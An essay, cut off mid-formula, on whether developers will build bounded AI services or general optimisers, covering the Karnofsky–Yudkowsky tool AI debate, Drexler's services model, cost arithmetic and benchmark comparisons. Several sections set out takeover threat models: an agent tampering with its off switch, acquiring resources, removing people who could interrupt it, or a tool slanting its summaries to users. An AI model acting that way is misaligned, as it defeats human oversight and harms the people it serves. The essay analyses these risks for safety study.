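# Bounded AI services or general optimisers: which would developers build by default?

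## Tools, services, agents and optimisers

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems do one defined job and stop, as a translation program does when it returns the translated page. Others pursue a goal through a series of actions that they select themselves. Developers choose a design for each system, deliberately or by habit. Since about 2011, people who study the risks of advanced AI have argued over which design the most capable systems will have if developers follow their own interests.

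Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that general intelligence could arrive as a growing collection of services rather than as a single machine that does everything. His critics answer that cost, competition and training methods push developers towards general, autonomous systems, whether or not anyone prefers them. The disagreement matters because the best-known arguments that AI could escape human control concern systems that pursue goals without limit, and developers would not need to build such systems if a collection of services could do the same useful work.

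A *bounded service* is an AI system that delivers a defined result for a task, using limited resources and time. LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the dispute, defines it in nearly the same words in its entry on Drexler's report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. A *tool AI* computes and displays options and leaves every action to a human. An *agent* chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A *general optimiser* is an agent with broad abilities that pursues a goal with no fixed end point and no limit on the resources it may use.

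Many writers say "agent" when they mean a general optimiser, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's report openly adopts that shorthand. A programmer who speaks of a coding agent means something much more limited. *Superintelligence 16*, the notes of an online reading group, points out that computer scientists apply the word even to "simple reflex" programs, which respond to inputs and have no goal. Some of the disagreement is only about this word. An agent can be a bounded service. For example, LessWrong's entry includes among services the "episodic" agents of reinforcement learning, which act for a fixed period and then stop.

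### Three properties that vary separately

A route planner differs from the AI system imagined in the worst scenarios in at least three ways. The first is breadth of ability, or the range of tasks the system does well. The second is freedom to act, or how much the system can change in the world before a person approves. The third is how bounded its goal is, which depends on whether the goal can be completed and whether anything caps the time and resources used to pursue it.

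| System | Breadth of ability | Freedom to act | Does the goal end? | Term that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | One task | None: it displays a route and the driver drives | Yes, when the route appears | Tool AI; bounded service |
| Translation system | One task, though the text may concern anything | None: it returns text | Yes, at the end of the text | Bounded service |
| Protein-structure predictor | One scientific task | None: it returns a predicted shape | Yes, with each prediction | Bounded service |
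| Coding agent | Broad within software, often beyond it | Considerable: it edits files, runs programs and tries again | Usually, when the tests pass or the budget runs out | Agent; also a bounded service if the limits hold |
| Hypothetical agent told to maximise a firm's profit for ever | Anything that affects profit | Wide: it moves money and signs contracts | No | General optimiser |

The properties that make a system alarming can vary separately, so the table's rows don't form a single scale from harmless to alarming. A thermostat acts all day without human approval and its goal never ends, yet it worries no one because it can only switch the heating on and off. A machine could also have complete knowledge but no way to affect anything.

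In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) named three kinds of broadly capable system. An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to pursue long-range objectives in the world, which makes it a general optimiser. All three are equally broad, but they differ in what they may do and when they stop.

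Bostrom doubted that these differences would hold up well at very high levels of ability. An oracle could give its user step-by-step instructions for achieving whatever a genie would have achieved, or print the source code of a genie. A "stop" command would rescue a genie's user only from benign failures, because a genie whose existing command had become a final goal would ignore the command to stop.

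Freedom to act is hard to define even for today's route planners. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents are superior to tools, Gwern observes that so many drivers follow the displayed routes that the planner changes traffic patterns without controlling any cars. The table's "none" for freedom to act therefore means only that the planner takes no *direct* action. How much protection that gives depends on how often users reject the system's suggestions.

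Developers used to settle all three properties when they wrote the program. In 2019 Slate Star Codex pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, were separate AIs, and that nobody had a reason to write one system that did both jobs. The *general-purpose model*, also called a foundation model, has weakened that example. Developers train such a model once on broad data, and users then prompt it to translate, summarise or write code. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples to fit the model to a particular job or manner. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) scores a system's attempts and strengthens the behaviour that led to higher scores.

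To let a model act, developers wrap it in ordinary software. This software reads the model's output, runs whatever web search, file edit or program the output calls for, and returns the result so that the model can produce its next step. The same model can therefore power a chat window that only returns text and a coding agent that changes a company's files. The model determines the range of tasks the system can handle, while the operator's permissions largely determine how freely it can act, and its instructions and budget largely determine when it stops. The operator's control is only partial because reinforcement learning can also shape what a model tends to pursue, and operators can't see those tendencies in the settings.

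### Why the end point matters

An *instrumental goal* is something that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, as a person might want money to buy a house. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. His 2014 book lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources as candidates. An agent can pursue these without malice or a will to live. The profit agent in the table would earn nothing if its operators switched it off, so its goal of making a profit is enough to give it a reason to stop them.

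An agent has more to gain from tampering with its off switch if its goal never ends. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that operators have a 1% chance of switching off any running system each night. An agent with an endless profit goal can expect to run for 1/0.01 = 100 days. If it tampers with the switch to halve the nightly risk, it can expect 200 days and roughly twice the profit. An agent whose task spans three nights finishes with probability 0.99³, or about 97%. Halving the risk raises that to 0.995³, or about 98.5%, a gain of only about 1.5 percentage points. If tampering takes even modest resources, or carries a modest chance that the operators notice, it isn't worthwhile for the agent with the three-night task.

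Likewise, another thousand computers will always help to increase a profit that has no upper limit, but they add nothing to a translation that is already complete.

Still, an end point alone is not enough. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* recounts an example from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory. He suggested that a machine designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job. That goal ends once the problem is solved, but it doesn't limit what the machine may consume before then, which is why the definition of a bounded service covers resources and time as well as a result. A spending cap that the operator's own software enforces is also a firmer bound than an instruction asking the agent to be frugal.

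The thesis applies only to agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence", a condition people easily drop when they repeat it. An agent has to be able to work out that its off switch could keep it from reaching its goal, and to do something about it. So the danger comes from the three properties together, and a developer who withholds any one of them removes much of that danger, at least on paper.

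### The quarrel over tool AI

The proposal to withhold freedom to act from an AI came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People kept asking him to assess the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on how to give a superhuman AI goals in harmony with human ones. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he declined to recommend it. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the Institute built such an AI and had its safety argument checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. He thought that an AI without freedom to act would be safer, and that this alternative was obvious. According to Gwern, he first raised the idea in 2011, in a discussion of a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute.

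Karnofsky's tool and agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the advice, and the program has no goal that misleading the driver would serve.

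Karnofsky's tool differed from the oracle of the earlier literature. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* defines an oracle as an AI that only answers questions, and asks how to confine one that might be unfriendly. On his account, a tool doesn't need to be confined because it has no motives to guard against.

He thought that the tool should be "our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. Practically all existing software could run as a tool, he argued, and usually did. It also seemed to him that considering and scoring actions was separable from executing them, though he called this an intuition in which he was not highly confident. He had answers ready for several objections:

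- A tool need not roam the world for data. It can treat D as fixed and report what further data it would like and why.
- A process of self-improvement need not produce an agent. It can halt after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool.
- People racing for power might build agents anyway. But they would be ignoring conventional caution, so the remedy is security measures that stop them.

In his reply about the race, Karnofsky accepts that the pressure exists. He was arguing about what a charity should work on, so he only needed to say that reckless people would not read the Institute's papers. His reply does not show that developers will resist the pressure to build agents.

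Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Institute replied within months in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). His main objection is that "show the user a plan" sounds safe only when it is described in English. To specify it mathematically, a designer needs a system that models the user, predicts how closely the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and selects an explanation on that basis, which means choosing outputs for their effect on a human mind.

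Yudkowsky listed the parts that Karnofsky's sketch assumed: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner that cannot check every possible action, and a function that explains the result. He said the most about the explanations. The chess computer Deep Blue's actual reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning machine claimed that a certain DNA sequence would yield a protein that cures cancer, no human could independently confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. A designer might therefore require that plans be understandable, but that requirement causes other problems. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that he is certain to die soon, and the patient despairs and kills himself, which makes the forecast accurate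 and ends the disease at no cost.

*Tools versus agents*, a follow-up post, imagines an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Any reader would immediately reject the first plan if the summary described it plainly. But Gwern reports Stuart Armstrong's worry that the summary may leave out the drawback that matters to humans, or may present the plan in the most attractive light.

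*Superintelligence 16* distinguishes a machine that searches for a *plan* the user could carry out from one that searches for a *string of words* to say to the user. If the machine scores plans by what they would achieve, an effective plan that sounds appalling still beats a persuasive one that achieves less, so the machine isn't rewarded for persuading the user. The user might overlook a flaw in a plan, but the machine hasn't selected plans for how well they hide flaws. This is a decent safeguard as long as designers score plans and words separately. Developers who train a chat model on people's ratings of its replies mix the two, because the ratings reflect both the words and how the reader took them.

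Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without asking permission, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. Software that consults people is more noticeable to them, but he argued that in most cases human advice costs too much or adds too little. This is an economic claim, and solving every problem he raised about explanation would not refute it.

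Two years later, Bostrom criticised the comparison between a tool and ordinary software. He noted that ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended, and that these failures are manageable because the software is weak. It is therefore a poor model for a powerful system. He also did not think developers could avoid generality by writing a special program for each task, because a modern economy has too many tasks and some would change before the programmers had finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage, and it would need to learn, reason and plan across domains. Drexler's model partly answers this, because its collection of services includes one that develops new services.

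Bostrom's main objection, however, concerns search. In the extreme case, a programmer writes a formal test of success and leaves the machine to look for anything that passes it. The solution may pass the test in a way nobody intended, and a user who carries it out brings about the same result as an agent would. The search itself may also be dangerous. A sophisticated program plans its own search, deciding what to explore and how to use its computing power, and one plan that raises its chance of success may start with acquiring more computers and removing the people who could interrupt it. At that point the tool has become an agent, though nobody designed it to be one. Bostrom concluded that if this is likely, developers may do better to build an agent deliberately, with its values in a known place where people can inspect them.

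Bostrom's evidence came from evolutionary algorithms, programs that breed and test designs by trial and error. Researchers used one to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor that engineers considered indispensable. It produced a circuit that worked as a radio receiver, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby personal computers. Experiments like this are good evidence that a search can find unintended solutions, but hardly any evidence that it would find a plan to seize computers. No circuit acted to gather resources or stop an experimenter, and Bostrom said that the search methods of the time were too weak to find such plans.

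### Three meanings of "default"

Karnofsky called the tool the default picture of AGI, but "default" can mean at least three things. It can mean what developers build first, what people use most (measured by users, money or completed tasks), or what would prevail if nobody intervened. Intervention here means a law or treaty against it, a pact among developers, or a company giving up profit to hold back. Ordinary commercial caution does not count. A bank that keeps a clerk in the loop to avoid costly mistakes is acting in its own interest.

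Developers might build tools first merely because early systems are too unreliable to act alone, in which case the early lead of tools wouldn't indicate what developers will build later. Bounded services might also handle nearly all of the world's tasks while a handful of general optimisers did the rest. Services would then be the default by volume, but that would offer little reassurance. According to *Superintelligence 16*, commenters on Karnofsky's essay objected that a single agent-like AI is enough to cause the problem.

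For this reason, much of the early debate did not address which systems would prevail. Karnofsky argued from what software had done so far, and Yudkowsky corrected his account of it. Bostrom's point about the advantage of software that learns new tasks, like Gwern's claim that agents will outcompete tools, concerns what would prevail. Counting the systems now in use cannot refute such claims, although if customers decline the supposed advantage for long enough, that ought to lower confidence in it. The answer may also differ from one property to the next. General-purpose models could become the default in every sense, and agents could follow them, without any developer finding a commercial reason to give a system a goal with no end point.

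## General-purpose models against specialised systems

Whether developers build one broad model or many narrow systems depends largely on two costs. The cost of making a system able to do a task favours general-purpose models, while the cost of running it each time someone uses it can favour specialised systems. When Drexler published his model of general intelligence as a collection of services in early 2019, most training budgets were small, so a developer wasted little by training a new system for each task. Budgets have grown enormously since then, which makes that waste much harder to ignore.

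### The cost of making a system

Suppose that a developer wants AI for *n* different tasks. If training a separate system for one task costs *S*, then separate systems for all of them cost *n* × *S*. Alternatively, the developer can spend *G* once on a general model and then *a* to adapt it to each task, for a total of *G* + *n* × *a*. The general model is cheaper when

*n* × *S* > *G* + *n* × *a*, which means *n* > *G* / (*S* − *a*),

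provided that adapting the model costs less than training a separate system.

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett made this argument in 2023 against a picture of the future he had taken from Drexler's report, though he allowed that Drexler may not have intended it. In that picture, developers train a model from scratch for each task, and automation spreads slowly from the tasks that need the least computing to those that need the most. Barnett illustrated his objection with invented figures, in which automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task.

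For one task the two approaches cost the same, because $999 billion plus $1 billion is $1 trillion. This matches the formula, 999 / (1,000 − 1) = 1. For ten tasks, separate systems cost $10 trillion, whereas the general model costs $999 billion + $10 billion = $1.009 trillion, or about a tenth as much. An eleventh task would add $1 trillion to the cost of separate systems but only $1 billion to the cost of the general model.

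Barnett was mainly interested in how this affects timing. A developer who pays $1 trillion per task will automate the most profitable tasks first and may leave the others for decades, whereas one who already owns the general model can automate nearly everything in quick succession, so much of the progress comes at once. He added that generality had increased gradually from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so it was debatable how sudden this progress would be. He also expected that only a few firms could afford *G*. Most AI services would then be built from a handful of base models, and a fault in one could reappear in services throughout the economy.

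Barnett's figures put the break-even point at one task, but with real figures it could be higher. If a separate system costs $10 million (*S*), a general model $1 billion (*G*) and each adaptation $1 million (*a*), the threshold is 1,000 / 9, so the general model is cheaper only from the 112th task. Few firms have 112 tasks to automate. But the general model's developer can spread *G* over thousands of customers, so no firm has to pay all of it. Each customer then compares *S* with *a* plus the price of access, and even a firm with a single task may choose the general model.

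The weak point of the argument is *a*, the cost of adapting the model to a new task. If little of what the model has learned elsewhere helps with that task, adapting it costs almost as much as building a new system from scratch. In the same example, raising *a* to $9.9 million raises the threshold from 112 tasks to 10,000. The formula also assumes that the adapted model does the job as well as the specialised system would, and only testing can show whether it does.

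### The cost of running it

Barnett himself explained why specialised systems might survive. A broad model usually costs more to run than a narrow one, so developers will want to compress a model as far as its task allows. He thought a translation model could be compressed a good deal, whereas a model doing a chief executive's job might need all the generality available.

A specialised system pays for itself when its saving per query, multiplied by the number of queries, exceeds the cost of making it. If a general model costs 1 cent per query and a specialised one costs 0.1 cents, each query saves 0.9 cents. A developer who spends $50,000 making the specialised model would then break even after about 5.6 million queries. That would take less than a week at a million queries a day, but about 150 years at a hundred a day.

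A specialised system need not cost *S* to make. A developer can fine-tune a small general-purpose model, or train it to imitate a larger one (distillation), for far less than training from scratch would cost. General models therefore make specialised ones cheaper, and many systems that customers would call specialised are general models with some extra training.

If the specialised system gives better answers, the developer should add the value of that improvement to the saving. The developer should also count only the queries that arrive before something replaces the system. General models keep getting better and cheaper, so a developer who needs three years of queries to recover the cost is betting that general models will improve little in that time.

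### Drexler's second look

Drexler reassessed his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models differed from anything he had anticipated. By then, a single general technology was translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions.

In 2019 Drexler had argued that a general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services, because its developers would have to fit many different functions into one autonomous system, and hiding that complexity inside the system would not remove it. Language models showed how one system could hold such a range of functions. Drexler accepted that this weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively. He also thought that general agents might be more directly within reach than he had supposed, and that somebody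 would probably build them, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable or safer than task-focused systems.

On the whole, however, he judged that his abstract model fitted the facts quite well. Companies were using fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts to fit general models to focused jobs, to get better performance, lower costs and more reliable behaviour. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier.

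This defence is fair, since the 2019 report had already recommended looking at the services that systems provide instead of how engineers implement them. But it means that Drexler's account of breadth rules out very little. If one network can supply every service, then discovering such a network is no longer evidence against the model. Drexler's claim that developers will keep giving systems bounded jobs could still be refuted.

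### Translation

Google Translate was once the standard example of a program with a single job, so translation is a natural area in which to compare general-purpose models with specialised systems. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests competing systems on texts they have not seen. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) compared 60 systems. Competing teams submitted 36, and the organisers added the other 24, which included general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, dedicated translation models and three commercial translation services.

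The organisers deliberately picked hard texts and gave every language model they ran the same generic instruction. Paid annotators marked the errors in the leading systems' output for 16 language pairs and, in all but two, also scored each passage from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs, and in ten of those it equalled or beat the human translation.

The table compares the different kinds of system by their average human scores in five of the language pairs. Annotators differed from pair to pair, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

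| From English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best fine-tuned entry | Commercial service "ONLINE-B" | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 83.8 | 88.4 (Algharb) | Not scored by humans | 82.1 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 85.7 (Algharb) | 78.0 | 89.2 |
| Serbian | 94.2 | 92.2 (Shy-hunyuan-MT) | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 72.6 (Wenyiil) | 60.2 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 63.2 (Shy-hunyuan-MT) | 51.8 | 87.5 |

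The fine-tuned entries did well, and Algharb beat every other system at translating into Chinese, but these entries were very different from the specialised systems of 2018. Algharb and Wenyiil both started from the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, a general language model (parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets). Shy-hunyuan-MT started from a 7-billion-parameter model in another general family. Kocmi and colleagues note that all but one of the outside teams used generative language models, and that 23 submissions gave an existing model further training. The cost to these teams was therefore *a* rather than *S*. Two small models that Charles University trained from scratch did not qualify for the human rankings.

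Shy-hunyuan-MT also shows how developers can overestimate a specialised system. Automatic scoring programs ranked it first in all but one language pair, while human annotators ranked it considerably lower. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the team's training method, which used similar programs to measure success, caused the gap. The system also translated poorly into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, scoring 1.7 against Gemini's 94.9.

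Gemini's lead was expensive. Translating the main test set cost about $251 with Gemini, $32 with GPT-4.1 and $2 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Gemini cost more partly because it reasoned at length before answering, producing 16.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with GPT-4.1's 3.5 million. Suppose a firm could make a specialised translator of acceptable quality for $50,000 and run it at the small model's price. Compared with using Gemini, the firm would save $249 on every job of this size and break even after 201 jobs, or about seven months at one job a day. Compared with using GPT-4.1, it would save only about $30 per job and need nearly 1,700 jobs to break even, which would take more than four and a half years at the same rate.

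The assumption about price favours the specialised system, because several of the strongest fine-tuned entries, including Algharb, generated multiple candidate translations and then selected one, which adds to the cost of each query. Paying for the general model is the sensible choice for a firm with modest volumes, but a firm that translates the whole web would choose the specialised system.

### Mathematics and programming contests

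At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the general approach overtook the specialised one in a single year. In July 2024 Google DeepMind entered two purpose-built systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

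At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental reasoning model. Google had again adapted a general model to the task, giving it extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. Formal systems keep one clear advantage, because a computer can check their proofs and readers don't have to take them on trust.

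Programming contests allow a closer comparison because OpenAI built both kinds of system and described them in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It began with o1, a general model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It then made a specialised version, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students.

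The specialisation had two parts. OpenAI first gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Its engineers then designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit:

1. Divide each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and generate 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write test inputs, run the candidates on them, and group together the programs that give identical outputs.
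3. Score the groups, using a learned measure of quality and penalties for failed tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

On Codeforces, which rates programmers on their contest results, o1 reached a rating of 1673 in simulated contests. The extra training raised that to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214, better than 98% of competitors. In the live 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Fifty submissions picked at random from its candidates would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points.

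Then OpenAI tested o3, its next general reasoning model, without the hand-designed procedure. An early version reached a Codeforces rating of 2724. Specialisation had added 541 points to o1's rating, and the next general model added another 510. On the same olympiad problems, o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The engineers simply generated 1,024 answers per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had also learned some of the methods that the engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi. For example, it often wrote a slow but simple program to check the output of its faster one.

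OpenAI took o3's win over o1-ioi as evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace hand-engineered strategies, but the experiment compared a newer general model with an older specialised one. OpenAI trained o3 with more compute than o1, and it did not report how much the old selection procedure would have added to o3's score. The o3 score also came from a later test, whereas o1-ioi had competed live. The practical lesson for a developer deciding whether to specialise is still the same, because OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the contest in 2024 and by February 2025 was publishing results from a general model that had made o1-ioi obsolete.

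Researchers continued to use hand-designed procedures in programming contests after that. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to generate many solutions. They grouped the solutions by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted answers in rotation, much as OpenAI had done with o1-ioi. This brought the model to gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a complete pipeline of selected problems, synthetic training data, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of answers, tested on the 2025 and 2026 olympiads. Specialisation seems most useful for improving weaker or more accessible models, and at the frontier its benefits may last only until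 the next general model is released.

### Medicine

The evidence from medicine is more contested. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are clinical tools that use language models to answer doctors' questions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) challenged the common claim that such tools are safer or more reliable than general models. *Nature Medicine* later published the study with newer models. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, this version compared the two clinical tools with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

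eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that general-purpose models beat specialised medical tools on all three tests. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini answered 97.4% correctly, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The gap was wider on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%. The general models also won the third test, which used real questions from doctors.

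One of the journal's reviewers objected strongly to the first version of the manuscript. In the published *Peer Review File* (2026), the reviewer accepts that general models may well score highly on standard benchmarks, but finds fundamental flaws in the study's design and conclusions.

A second study then produced the opposite ranking. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. They had 149 practising US doctors compare pairs of answers in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each one. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

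The researchers scored each system by subtracting its percentage of losses from its percentage of wins. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. Many comparisons ended in a draw. When doctors compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 for accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and saw no difference in about 40%.

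OpenEvidence supplied the questions for this study, generated the survey and emailed it to 12,000 doctors, of whom 1.2% completed it. The researchers, who have no affiliation with the company, agreed the plan with it beforehand and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence still led among doctors who had no account with it, though by a smaller margin. Answer length may explain some of GPT-5.5's poor showing, because its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

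Each study drew its real-world questions from the users of one of the competitors, and in each study that competitor won. Feng and colleagues point out that the earlier study took its questions from a corporate ChatGPT service, and that doctors may bring different problems to different tools. But the choice of questions cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because both studies also used HealthBench and their rankings conflicted there too. On that benchmark, OpenEvidence trailed far behind in the first study but led on accuracy by 14.1 points in the second.

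The method of grading probably accounts for some of this. HealthBench uses rubrics, lists of points that a good answer should contain, and a system can satisfy a rubric without giving the answer a specialist would prefer. On the real-world questions, the first study had 12 doctors from one institution score each answer separately on a four-point scale, while the second had specialists compare two answers side by side. The systems also changed between the studies. If I had to pick, I would favour specialists' side-by-side judgements over exam scores as a guide to daily practice, but a single survey with such a low response rate and a sponsor with such a strong interest in the result is weak support for a purchase.

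The two results conflict less than the headlines suggest. OpenEvidence is a language model with training on medical literature, and Feng and colleagues conclude that careful engineering for a particular group of users improves a system, not that general models can't do the job. They gave the general models web search but few special instructions, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap. *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark of clinical cases, found that the general models o3 and GPT-5 outperformed the other AI systems, and it recommends that developers of medical AI build on stronger general models. Neither side can yet show which kind of tool is better for patients. Spichak, who reported on the dispute for the publisher JMIR, found a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on patient outcomes.

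The number of questions a system answers may matter more than either ranking. Doctors send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day. If specialisation made each answer worth one cent more, the gain would be over $3.6 million a year, enough to pay for a good deal of fine-tuning.

### Where specialised systems persist

In some fields a general language model has never been the natural choice. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which was trained on decades of laboratory measurements, predicts the coordinates of a protein's atoms. Its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A chatbot asked for a protein's structure does better to call such a program than to generate an answer itself.

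Weather forecasting is similar. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model, trained on past weather records, alongside its physics-based simulation, which runs on a supercomputer. The Centre reported that the AI model was more accurate on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

Chess engines such as Stockfish examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer and beat every human player. When Kaggle, a Google-owned competition site, held a chess tournament for general-purpose models in August 2025, the games included elementary blunders. General models have improved a lot since then, but even one that matched Stockfish's play by reasoning in words would use far more computing on each move.

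Specialised AI persists in medicine partly for legal reasons. By January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. The agency authorises a device for a stated use, and the manufacturer has to show that the device does that job. A general-purpose model is difficult to authorise this way until someone narrows its purpose.

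In all these fields, skill with language transfers poorly to the core of the task. The inputs and outputs are atomic coordinates, air pressures, board positions or pixels, and good specialised data are plentiful. In the first formula, *a* is close to *S*. The specialised systems are also cheap to run, and the tasks change slowly enough for developers to recover their costs. Most of these fields have a clear test of success, but that can't explain why general models haven't taken over, because they did take over in programming contests, which also have one.

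Specialised scientific models have also become more general within their fields. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and other molecules, which its predecessor did not. Microsoft trained Aurora on a wide range of atmospheric data, then fine-tuned it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. The training-cost argument applies whenever related tasks have enough in common, whether or not the model is a chatbot.

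Specialised language models may also have a future inside agents. Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in 2025 that small models (roughly, those under 10 billion parameters) should handle most of an agent's calls to a language model. Many of those calls are repetitive and narrow, such as extracting a date from an email or producing a command in a fixed format. They proposed recording an agent's calls, grouping similar ones, fine-tuning a small model for each group, and keeping a large model for the rest. They estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents.

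The researchers estimated these shares and did not rebuild the agents to check them. Their employer, NVIDIA, has a commercial interest in both small and large models. It publishes small models and sells the hardware that runs them, including chips for personal computers, so it gains if AI spreads to more machines. It also gains from large models, which need its most expensive chips. The savings in running costs support the proposal for any agent with enough traffic, and the disputed ratio changes them only slightly. A small model that is 10 times cheaper saves 90% of the cost of a call, and one that is 30 times cheaper saves about 97%.

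### A broad model in a bounded job

Every contest in this section set a bounded task. Gemini stopped once it had translated a document, o3 was allowed 50 submissions per problem, and the clinical tools each returned an answer for a doctor to read. General models won many of these contests while working as bounded services. Drexler had used translation to make this point, since a good translator needs to know about almost everything but finishes its job at the end of the text.

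A developer who chooses a general model over a specialised one gives up the limits that come from a lack of ability. A chess engine cannot send an email, whatever its instructions. A general model that works as a translator may be able to do much else, so its limits have to come from how developers train it and how operators set it up. Drexler acknowledged this in 2023, when he warned that a language model can readily take on the role of a system that pursues dangerous goals if someone prompts it to.

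Still, the costs examined here give developers a reason only to make models broader. A company that has spent billions on a general model can recover the money by selling an enormous number of bounded jobs. Neither formula includes a reward for letting the model act without approval or for giving it a goal that never ends. Any such reward must come from something other than the cost of training and running models.

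## The economic pressure to let AI act without human approval

A firm that lets a model act without approval saves the approver's wages and the time spent waiting for approval. Gwern expects these savings to make customers prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse, because people want a result and advice still leaves them with work to do. For example, a driver would rather be driven than get good directions, and an investor would rather have the profit than a tip on which share to hold for a few microseconds. Gwern also argues that acting makes systems more capable, but the commercial argument would hold even if agents and tools were equally capable.

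### How approval limits speed

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when they speed up one part of it. It applies equally well to a job that people and machines share. If human approval takes a share *h* of the total time, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

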